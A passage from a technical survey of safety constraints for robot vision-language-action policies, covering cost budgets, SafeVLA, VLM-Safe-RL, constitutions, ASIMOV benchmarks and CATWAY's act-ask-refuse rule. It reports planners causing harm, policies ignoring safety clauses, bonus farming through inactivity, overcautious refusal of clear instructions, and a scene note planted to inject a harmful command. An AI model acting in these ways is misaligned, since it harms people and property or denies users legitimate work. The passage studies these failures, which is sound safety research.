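| Around it, past the books | 6 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Both routes stay within the shared budget, so the multiplier falls to zero and the robot learns to take the route over the laptop because it earns a higher reward. The total cost does not show that the cup spends six times as long above the laptop as the designer intended.

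With separate budgets, the same route exceeds the semantic budget by 5, so the semantic multiplier λ_s rises. Once λ_s passes 0.67, the penalty of 6λ_s outweighs the route's 4 extra units of reward, and training favours going around.

Changing the weights helps only partly. The weighted constraint is

w_m J_m + w_s J_s ≤ w_m d_m + w_s d_s,

so a policy with no measured cost can have a semantic cost as high as

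J_s = d_s + (w_m / w_s) d_m.

With weights of 1 and 6, this limit is 1 + 6/6 = 2 steps above the laptop, twice the intended number. A policy that never crosses the laptop can touch the books for 6 + 6 × 1 = 12 steps. Raising w_s tightens the first limit and loosens the second, so no choice of weights enforces both intended limits.

*Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) compares the two approaches on a simulated car that incurs costs for entering hazard zones, touching vases and setting vases in motion. With a limit on the sum alone, the car earned a return of 12.5 at a total cost of 17.2. With a separate limit and multiplier for each cost, one setting earned 14.15 at a total cost of 12.45. This result supports separate budgets in general, but it comes from one of several settings, and all three costs were measured, so the experiment didn't test separate budgets with a semantic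 judge.

### SafeVLA's simulator rules

A simulator records what every object is, so it can measure costs for violations that depend on an object's identity. *SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used such costs to fine-tune a VLA for a mobile robot with an arm. The robot explores simulated houses to find objects and pick them up. The researchers chose five categories of violation and wrote a program to detect each one.

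| Category | Condition for a cost of 1 | What a real robot would lack |
|---|---|---|
| Corner | The robot collides where little of the nearby floor is reachable | Little, given a good floor map and a contact sensor |
| Blind spot | It hits an object that it saw earlier but can't see now | The identity of the object it hit |
| Fragile collection | It touches an object that has moved or changed and that belongs to a tight cluster | An exact record of which objects moved |
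| Critical point | An unstable object moves or changes | A test of every object's stability |
| Dangerous equipment | It touches and disturbs an object on a list of dangerous items | A reliable label for every object |

For corners and dangerous equipment, the cost falls on the step in which the violation happens. The other three depend on earlier events, and their cost falls only on the last step of the violation. A robot that reaches carelessly into a crowded shelf therefore incurs no fragile-collection cost until something moves. Zhang and colleagues leave spreading this cost over earlier steps to future work.

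The stability test is the hardest to reproduce outside a simulator. The program gives every object a small push, runs the physics for a few frames, records which objects moved beyond a threshold, and restores the scene. A real robot can't push every object in a kitchen and return each one to its place between actions.

The category names also imply checks that the rules don't make. As printed, the fragile-collection rule applies to movable objects that are close together, whatever they are made of, so it would cover a heap of cushions but not a wine glass standing alone. The dangerous-equipment rule applies to whole objects, so if a knife is on the list, picking it up by the handle is a violation. On the project page for *SafeVLA*, one example of a dangerous-equipment violation is a robot pushing a cooler across the floor.

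The trained policy uses only two camera images and the instruction, so it can run without the simulator's information. The lack of those measurements would matter when continuing to train the policy on a real robot or checking whether it was still safe there. Zhang and colleagues tested only in simulation and recommend physical barriers or filters for real use. Their constraints are the same for every instruction, so a user can't add a rule in words.

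### SafeVLA's results

The table gives the success rate and the average total cost per episode. FLaRe is the same VLA fine-tuned for reward alone.

| Task | FLaRe | FLaRe with costs subtracted from reward | SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2% / 12.4 | 75.0% / 4.8 | 86.5% / 1.9 |
| Pick up an object | 91.2% / 7.1 | 91.8% / 7.5 | 92.8% / 0.4 |
| Find and pick up | 60.5% / 43.4 | 45.0% / 18.2 | 63.7% / 8.1 |

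Zhang and colleagues report that SafeVLA reduced cost by 83.58% compared with FLaRe. That figure matches the drop in the sum of the three tasks' costs, from 62.8 to 10.3, so it mostly reflects the third task. A run with violations could still count as a success, which probably helps explain why these success rates are higher than SafeVLA's in Tayal and Nambi's tests.

The adjustable multiplier did better than a fixed penalty. On the first task, the cost limit was 2.32, or 20% of FLaRe's cost in training, and no fixed penalty that met this limit reached SafeVLA's success rate. On a separate set of nearly impossible tasks, SafeVLA's average cost was 2.2 and FLaRe's was 71.7, mainly because FLaRe kept colliding with things.

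Varied training scenes also helped. After the same training in simple one-room scenes without the five kinds of hazard, cost on the first task was 5.0 instead of 1.9, and success fell to 64.5%.

SafeVLA's main text gives each constraint its own multiplier, but its training details describe adding all the costs with equal weight and using one multiplier and one budget. Knocking a knife off a table therefore adds as much to the total as one bump in a corner, and a policy could use its whole budget knocking knives off tables. The published costs are totals over all five categories, so they don't show whether this happened.

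### VLM-Safe-RL

SafeVLA's costs all come from the simulator. *Seeing Before Colliding* (Tetteh and Fleming, June 2026) proposed combining the simulator's collision cost with a CLIP danger score. Tetteh and Fleming expected the score to rise before a collision, so that the multiplier could respond in advance. In September they published a fuller evaluation of the method, VLM-Safe-RL, and found no evidence that the score gave such advance warning.

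VLM-Safe-RL combines two of the five methods, using CLIP's safe score for reward shaping and its danger score for the multiplier term. After each epoch of 20,000 steps, training computes

g = (J_C − d) + η₂ (ū − τ).

J_C is the average collision cost per episode, d is the budget of 25, and ū is the danger score averaged over the steps of each episode and then over episodes. The reference level τ is 0.5 and the weight η₂ is 0.01. λ increases when g is positive and decreases when it is negative. The collision cost stays the same, and the policy does not receive the images that CLIP scores.

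The tests covered only driving and navigation. The driving tests used three settings in the MetaDrive simulator, with increasingly dense traffic and larger maps. In the Bullet task, a car must reach a goal while avoiding eight puddles and a moving box. None of the tests used a robot arm or included rules about handling objects.

A violation is an episode with a cost above 25, and a catastrophe is one with a cost above 100. The baseline is PPO-Lagrangian without CLIP.

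| Environment | Training runs per method | Catastrophes: baseline / with CLIP | Violations: baseline / with CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive Easy | 3 | 14.0% / 32.7% | 18.0% / 38.7% |
| MetaDrive Medium | 5 | 26.0% / 28.0% | 32.8% / 36.0% |
| MetaDrive Hard | 10 | 31.6% / 19.4% | 39.2% / 26.0% |
| Bullet | 6 | 13.2% / 12.7% | 20.8% / 19.8% |

On MetaDrive Hard, the 95% interval for the change in catastrophes is −21.8 to −3.2 percentage points. On Easy it is +5.3 to +35.3, though with only three runs per method. Tetteh and Fleming have not found the cause of the increase. The changes on Medium and Bullet could easily be due to chance.

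The size of the improvement on Hard is uncertain too. When Tetteh and Fleming repeated the CLIP training with five new runs and the same settings, the catastrophe rate was 27.6% instead of 19.4%. All the MetaDrive tests also used scenarios from the training pool, so they don't show how the policies would drive on unfamiliar roads.

They also trained cars in the FormulaOne racing simulator. The catastrophe rate with CLIP was 8.0%, which was higher than the 2.5% for a baseline with closely matched settings but lower than the 18.3% for one with different settings.

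### Why the multiplier hardly changed

The two terms in g have very different sizes. J_C is a total over as many as 1,000 steps, while ū is an average per step and can't exceed 1. In the racing simulator ū averaged 0.624, so the CLIP term was

0.01 × (0.624 − 0.5) = 0.00124.

Across all the training runs that used the term, the median gap between J_C and the budget was 15.2, about 12,000 times as large.

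Adam, the optimiser that updates λ, divides each gradient by its recent typical magnitude, so the gradient's size has less effect on the update. In two runs on MetaDrive Hard, the first epoch exceeded the budget by 45 and by 150, yet λ rose from 0.001 to 0.036 in both. The CLIP term could therefore substantially change the first update only by reversing the sign of g. It never reversed the sign of a nonzero gap in 8,572 epochs. When Tetteh and Fleming replayed the recorded updates without the term, λ changed by at most 0.00036.

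A larger η₂ would have changed λ, but probably not usefully. For the CLIP term to match a gap of 15.2, η₂ would have to be about 123. In the racing simulator, the epoch averages of the danger score stayed between 0.607 and 0.629, so with that weight the term would stay between 13.2 and 15.9. This is close to a constant, and lowering the budget from 25 to about 10 would have almost the same effect.

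Because the multiplier term had almost no influence, VLM-Safe-RL effectively tested reward shaping. The image content may not have mattered even for the shaping, since a constant confidence did as well as CLIP's actual confidence in the later audit, *It Is Not Seeing the Hazard*.

### Safer driving or less driving

Some of the improvement on MetaDrive Hard may come from cars that barely drove. With CLIP, 28.6% of episodes had zero cost and a return below 20, compared with 5.2% for the baseline. This 23-point increase is larger than the 12-point drop in catastrophes. But those episodes came mostly from two of the ten CLIP runs, and nine of the ten had fewer catastrophes than the matching baseline run, so inactivity is unlikely to explain the whole improvement.

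The bonus may encourage inactivity. It adds about 0.06 per step, or at most about 62 over a full episode. In MetaDrive, neither a collision nor leaving the road ends the episode, so the car doesn't earn more of the bonus by avoiding them. If reaching the destination ends the episode, however, the car earns more of the bonus by not arriving. Tetteh and Fleming did not test this explanation.

In the racing simulator, the bonus also made it hard to see how little the cars achieved. One method using CLIP ended training with an average return of 63.9, of which 63.6 was the bonus. Separate tests covered six methods, with and without CLIP, over 1,000 episodes, and no car completed the first of the track's seven stages. Anyone who adds a semantic score to the reward should report the task reward separately, along with a measure of progress such as distance travelled.

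### When an averaged cost only moves the budget

The multiplier term has a further limitation, which would remain if its scale were right. Suppose the average semantic score is a linear function of the true cost for every policy:

ū = α J_C + β.

The update treats a policy as within the limit when g ≤ 0. Substituting for ū gives

(J_C − d) + η₂ (α J_C + β − τ) ≤ 0.

Collecting the terms in J_C and dividing by 1 + η₂α, which has to be positive, gives

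J_C ≤ (d + η₂ (τ − β)) / (1 + η₂ α).

The semantic score has dropped out and the right-hand side is a fixed number, so this is the original constraint with a different budget. The allowed policies, and therefore the best policy, are the same as if only the budget had changed.

This holds even for a perfect detector. Suppose a judge outputs 1 on every collision step and 0 otherwise, and each episode lasts 1,000 steps. Then ū = J_C / 1000, so α is 0.001 and β is 0. With d = 25, η₂ = 100 and τ = 0.01, the new budget is 26 / 1.1, or 23.6. Adding the judge therefore has the same effect as changing d from 25 to 23.6 in the settings file. In the racing simulator, ū was nearly constant, so α was close to 0 and the budget moved from 25 to about 24.999.

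*It Is Not Seeing the Hazard* proves this for a semantic cost added to the measured cost under one budget. The linear relation must hold for every policy, and neither paper tests whether CLIP scores satisfy it. The proof covers only which policies are allowed, so training could still take a different path to the same solution.

A separate budget doesn't avoid the problem. If α is positive, the limit ū ≤ d_s is equivalent to J_C ≤ (d_s − β) / α. This is a second limit on J_C, so only the stricter of the two has any effect.

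The result doesn't apply to the cup and the laptop, because two policies that touch the books equally often can spend very different amounts of time above the laptop. A semantic cost is useful only when it varies between policies with the same measured cost. An engineer can check this by plotting average semantic cost against average measured cost for a range of policies. Points on a straight line would mean the judge adds nothing to the constraint. Scattered points could mean that the judge adds information or that it makes errors, and telling these apart requires frames with reliable labels.

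### Counting one event twice

If a contact sensor and a judge both report the same touch, adding their costs counts it twice. Suppose the rule allows an average of two steps of contact with a wine bottle, the sensor detects every touch, and the judge detects 56% of them, about the rate of Gemini Robotics-ER in Tabbara and colleagues' test. Ignoring false alarms, each step of contact adds an average of 1.56 to the total cost, so a limit of 2 allows an average of only 1.28 steps, and fewer if the judge detects more touches.

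Double counting also gives a visible touch a cost of 2 and a hidden one a cost of 1, so the policy can still lower its total cost by touching things out of the camera's view.

Charging the larger of the two costs removes the double counting. It is equivalent to using the smaller margin, because

max(−min(h_m, h_s), 0) = max(c_m, c_s),

where c_m and c_s are the two costs. Qu and colleagues do something similar when they cap a VLM's safety score with a risk signal from the simulator.

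The two margins need a common scale before the smaller one can serve as the combined margin. If the measured margin is 4 centimetres and the judge's margin is 0.7 in log-odds, the smaller number is 0.7, but with the distance in metres, the smaller number is 0.04. The units don't affect whether the combined margin is negative, but they do affect which signal a critic learns from in safe states. Dividing each margin by a typical value, such as 10 centimetres for the distance, avoids most of this problem.

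False alarms are harder to handle. Gemini Robotics-ER flagged 4.8% of safe frames. If these errors were independent, a safe 100-step episode would have a 99% chance of containing at least one, which would make its lowest margin negative. Errors in neighbouring frames tend to occur together, so the real chance would be lower. With separate budgets, the designer can allow for false alarms by adding their average number, here 4.8 per episode, to the semantic budget.

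### Which signal should prevail

When the judge and the sensor disagree, which to trust depends on the rule. If the rule limits a physical quantity, such as contact, force or distance, the sensor should take precedence, and the judge should not be able to cancel a measured violation. An alarm from the judge alone is still worth recording, because the robot may have touched something with a part that has no sensor.

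For a rule about meaning, such as the liquids rule, a measured cost of zero is not evidence of safety, so the judge's cost has to override it even though the judge makes more mistakes than the sensor. People can correct the judge's mistakes by labelling frames, but sensor readings can't be used to correct them.

Many household rules need both a semantic judgment and a measurement. For "be gentle with fragile things", a judge can decide which objects are fragile, and a force sensor can then check each contact. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026), a simulated benchmark with 66 base scenarios, combines the two in this way. Its scenarios include fragile objects and heated cookware, and its constraints limit quantities such as contact force and clearance. This arrangement is probably best wherever a rule allows it. The judge needs to label each object only once, so it can use several views, and a person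 can check the label before the robot moves. However, a wrong label does more damage because it applies to the whole episode instead of a single frame.

If the harm would be severe and permanent, the objective should use the smaller of the semantic and measured margins, so that a violation on either one counts. More false alarms would reach the policy, and the robot would take more detours and refuse more harmless requests. Tayal and Nambi already train a critic on a single margin from a VLM, so a measured margin would be simple to add, although they did not test this.

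## When the task and the safety rule conflict

When an instruction seems to require an action that breaks a safety rule, the right response depends on why the instruction and the rule conflict. A cost can show that the action breaks the rule, but it doesn't determine what the robot should do.

Sometimes the robot can follow the rule by doing the task another way. If a user wants a cup on a coaster and a laptop lies in between, the robot can carry the cup around the laptop instead of over it. Sometimes the task itself breaks the rule, as in "put the glass of water on the laptop", so no route helps. Sometimes the rule is wrong for the task. A rule against ever touching a blade would stop the robot from scrubbing a knife that the user asked it to wash.

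| Response | Cup past the laptop | Glass on the laptop | Wash the knife |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the rule strictly first | Detours | Leaves the glass where it is | Leaves the blade dirty |
| Trade cost against reward | Detours if the penalty outweighs the extra travel | Obeys if the reward is high enough | Washes if the reward is high enough |
| Replan | Detours | Finds no safe plan | May only rinse it |
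| Ask | Wastes the user's time | May reveal a mistake | Can obtain an exception |
| Refuse | Fails a safe task | Prevents the damage | Fails a reasonable task |

Replanning suits the cup case, and RoboGuard's plan repair is one way to do it. A planner can't distinguish the other two cases, because both leave it with no permitted plan. They differ because the liquids rule is meant to prevent exactly what the user requested, while the blade rule was probably written with grasping in mind.

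### What a finite penalty allows

Suppose a robot earns a reward R for a task, loses K if it breaks a rule, and estimates the chance of a violation as p. Refusing earns 0, so the robot acts whenever R − pK is positive.

| Task | R | p | Net value, K = 50 | Net value, K = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry a cup around the laptop | 10 | 2% | 9 | −10 |
| Put the glass on the laptop | 10 | 100% | −40 | −990 |
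| The same request, marked urgent | 60 | 100% | 10 | −940 |

With a penalty of 50, the robot breaks the safety rule to carry out the urgent request. A penalty of 1,000 prevents that but also stops the harmless delivery, because a 2% risk of a violation carries an expected penalty of 20. Any penalty between 60 and 500 works for all three tasks, but it fails once a task is worth more than the penalty.

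A budget has a similar weakness, because the policy with the highest reward uses its allowed violations where they increase reward the most. If the robot may break the rule once in 100 tasks, it will break it for the urgent request.

Under a strict order of priority, the robot compares risks first and considers reward only to break ties, so a higher reward never justifies more risk. If delivering a cup carries a 2% risk of violating the safety rule and standing still carries none, the robot will never deliver the cup. In practice, someone has to choose a level of risk that counts as safe enough.

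### Safety clauses that policies ignore

The simplest approach is to add the rule to the instruction and let the policy resolve any conflict. Tabbara and colleagues show two cases where this failed with π0.5, a widely used VLA. In one, the arm was told not to hit or grasp any object, but it still tried to grasp a bowl and repeatedly hit a box on the way. In the other, it was told to open a drawer without touching anything else, but it put a bowl on top of the drawer.

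Two examples are too few to estimate a failure rate, but Bae and colleagues saw a similar result in a larger test, where adding "Be very careful" hardly changed how cautiously a VLA acted.

Robots that use a language model as a planner understand such clauses better, but they can still accept hazardous tasks. In SafeAgentBench, an early benchmark of planning agents described in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, the most cautious of eight agents rejected only 10% of explicitly hazardous tasks.

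*LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six current models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, as planners for a robot arm and found that they still cause harm. Its benchmark, RoboRisk, has 92 simulated tasks and 13 on a physical robot. The benchmark separates tasks that the robot should refuse, such as putting a phone in water, from tasks that need a safer plan, such as moving a cup past a laptop. Refusing counts as a success only for the first group. Harm outranks completion, so carrying the cup over the laptop counts as harm even if the cup reaches its destination.

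Harm rates ranged from 9.06% to 76.92%. The highest figure probably comes from the physical robot, since it equals 10 out of 13. Claude Opus 5.5 dropped a phone into a bowl of water, and GPT-6 Astra carried a cup of milk over a power strip.

Zhu and colleagues then added three checks, called gates. A fast model scores the safety of the task before planning, of each action before it runs, and of irreversible steps such as opening the gripper or pouring. Only the task gate can end the task. When either of the other gates rejects a step, the planner has to propose an alternative, which suits conflicts where the robot can do the task another way.

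The gates reduced harm for all six planners and largely preserved task completion. Four planners caused no harm on the physical robot, though 13 tasks are too few to rule out a substantial harm rate. Some models became overly cautious when people were near the physical robot, although they worked smoothly in similar simulated scenes.

### Constitutions for robots

A robot constitution is a list of behavioural rules in plain language, placed before every request to a model. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to generate such rules from images. A VLM looked at ordinary scenes of homes and offices and proposed a dangerous addition to each, such as a chainsaw on a table, which an image generator then added to the image. The VLM then wrote several contexts for the new image, good and bad instructions for each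 context, and rules against the bad instructions, such as never pointing a running chainsaw at a living being.

The contexts can change whether an action is right. Using the chainsaw on a table leg may be right for a demolition robot but wrong for a robot butler.

To assemble a constitution, a model adds each rule only if it is new and creates no ethical conflict with the others. A language model then invents a situation where a rule is wrong for the task, writes an amendment to cover it, and repeats the process. For instance, Isaac Asimov's First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being, which would rule out life-saving surgery. The amendment requires the robot to minimise harm instead.

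Sermanet and colleagues tested the resulting constitutions on their ASIMOV benchmark, which contains scenes, injury scenarios based on hospital reports, and ethical dilemmas. Gemini 1.5 Pro, now an old model, decides whether an instruction violates the constitution. Its score is the share of answers that match people's judgments of whether the instruction is undesirable. In a second, adversarial mode, the researchers prompt the model to swap good and bad but still follow the constitution.

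| Constitution | Characters | Normal mode | Adversarial mode | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Three Laws, amended ten times | 1,101 | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
| 32 rules from science fiction, amended twice | 12,545 | 85.8% | 78.9% | 82.3% |
| 128 rules from images, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

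The top alignment rate of 84.3% is an average of the normal and adversarial modes. In normal use, the best constitution raised alignment by about 4 percentage points over using none. Most of its advantage came from the adversarial mode, where a model without a constitution has no rules to keep it to ordinary values. This constitution was also the best of 339, so part of its lead may be luck. Amending improved the rules generated from images but made the Three Laws worse.

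Amended rules can still be wrong for a task. In a live demonstration, a model with a generated constitution allowed a knife to be used on a banana but rejected the action when a hand lay on the board instead. On another occasion, it rejected cutting the banana because it classified the banana as fragile.

### Knowing the danger and obeying the limit

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduced ASIMOV-2.0, which tests a model's knowledge of hazards separately from its obedience to a stated limit. It has 319 written injury scenarios, 287 generated videos and 164 images paired with constraints. Under one constraint, the robot can lift up to 10 kilograms with each arm and nothing over 20 kilograms, and the model must point to the items the robot may lift. Pointing to any forbidden item is a violation.

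GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the likely injury in the written scenarios 92.3% of the time on average. The best accuracy at judging how an action would affect safety was only 74%. On the images, models violated the constraints in 38.6% to 75% of cases. Longer reasoning helped. Models evidently find it easier to identify a hazard than to apply a rule to what the camera shows.

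Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that Google's July 2026 model outperforms its predecessor and other frontier models at following safety instructions and detecting people nearby. Google also launched ASIMOV-Agentic. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, says it tests whether a model refuses unsafe commands to a VLA, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks for human help when uncertain. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) notes that ASIMOV-Agentic does not include faults or disturbances that occur partway through a task.

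### When to act, ask or refuse

In *CATWAY*, Derner (2026) treats the choice between acting, asking and refusing as a problem of minimising expected loss. Derner classes instructions as clear, ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe. "Put a bolt in tray 1" is ambiguous if the robot has three types of bolt. For two of the test settings, an assembly cell and a delivery robot, Derner wrote 25 tasks per setting and gave each task one version of every class, so a model can't identify the class from the task alone.

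The operator sets a loss for every combination of action and condition. These are Derner's values.

| Action | Clear | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execute | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the robot assigns a 93% probability to an instruction being clear and 7% to its being unsafe. The expected loss is 0.07 × 20 = 1.40 for executing, 0.93 + 0.14 = 1.07 for asking, and 3.72 for refusing, so the robot asks. It executes only when the probability that the instruction is clear exceeds 18/19, or about 94.7%, and refuses only when the probability that it is unsafe exceeds 60%.

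These losses are finite, so the robot will still act when it estimates a risk of up to about 5%. Raising the loss for an unsafe execution from 20 to 100 lowers that limit to about 1% but makes the robot ask more questions.

The rule can only be as reliable as the probabilities it uses. CATWAY asks a language model to classify each instruction ten times and, in a separate query, to score its ambiguity, infeasibility and risk. A logistic regression fitted to 432 labelled household instructions turns the classifications and scores into four probabilities. The scores are necessary because the ten classifications usually agree. Without the scores, two of the six model configurations never executed a clear instruction.

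CATWAY executed none of the 142 unsafe test instructions in any of the six configurations, which used three small models with and without reasoning. Across all 852 trials, it refused 849 times and asked a question the other three times. But a plain prompt to execute, ask or refuse led to only one unsafe execution in the same tests, so this result isn't strong evidence that CATWAY is safer than the plain prompt.

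The clearer gain was in average loss, which fell from 0.83 to 0.28 per household instruction. The price was more needless caution.

| Household tests | CATWAY | Plain prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions that led to a question | 29% | 23% |
| Clear instructions executed | 72% | 92% |
| Model queries per decision | 11 | 1 |

About 20% of the household instructions were ambiguous, so even a perfect system would have asked for clarification on those. But CATWAY also questioned or refused 28% of the clear instructions, compared with 8% for the plain prompt. The tests used only text, and no robot carried out the plans. With camera input, an unsafe instruction could seem clear if the vision system misidentified a laptop as a book.

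Tabbara and colleagues told their filter to make the arm grasp a cube of a certain colour when the scene contained only cylinders. The arm still grasped the blocks in the right order in 64% of scenes. They point out that whether the filter should refuse or accept the closest match depends on what the user meant by the rule.

### Who may override a rule

When a robot asks about an instruction, the person who answers must have the authority to do so. CATWAY counts an order from an unauthorised person as unsafe, even if the action is harmless. It also never executed an unsafe instruction when a scripted user insisted, answering its question with "Yes, exactly as I said. Go ahead", though real users may argue more persuasively.

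Sermanet and colleagues write that "Humans have the final say", meaning that people should review and edit a constitution before a robot uses it. A factory might require robots to freeze when people approach, while a hospital needs them to work near people. Zhu and colleagues similarly let users adapt the safety policy that their gates enforce. But few people could check a constitution of 298,000 characters, about the length of a short novel.

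The case for letting users override rules is strongest when the rule is wrong for the task. The user knows that the knife needs washing, or that the cup is empty, and a robot that can't accept this is useless for the job. False alarms cause more needless refusals. Derner also cites a user study in which people preferred a robot that tried something to one that refused. People who are refused too often may switch the safety system off.

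One problem with letting the user decide is that the person giving the order may not be the one who gets hurt. A user can reasonably risk their own laptop, but not a colleague's laptop or a child's hand. Frequent questions also encourage people to say yes without thinking. In CATWAY's household tests, at most three of roughly 770 questions concerned an unsafe instruction, so a user would have little reason to read them carefully.

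Attackers can also exploit an override. One RoboRisk task includes a note in the scene with an instruction to put a power bank in water. A robot that can read has to distinguish such a note from its user's instructions, and being confident about what the note means doesn't establish who has authority. *ARC* (2026) similarly criticises ASIMOV-Agentic for testing a model's behaviour without addressing what a particular robot is authorised to do at a particular site.

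Authority should probably depend on who bears the risk. Anyone nearby should be able to stop the robot, since a mistaken stop usually causes only a delay. Users could suspend rules that protect their own property, but they would need approval from whoever is responsible for the site to suspend rules that protect other people.

An exception should also be narrow. For the knife, it could let the robot touch only that blade, at the sink, until the washing is finished. Limits on speed, force and distance from people would still apply, so the robot wouldn't be allowed to swing the knife past someone's arm.
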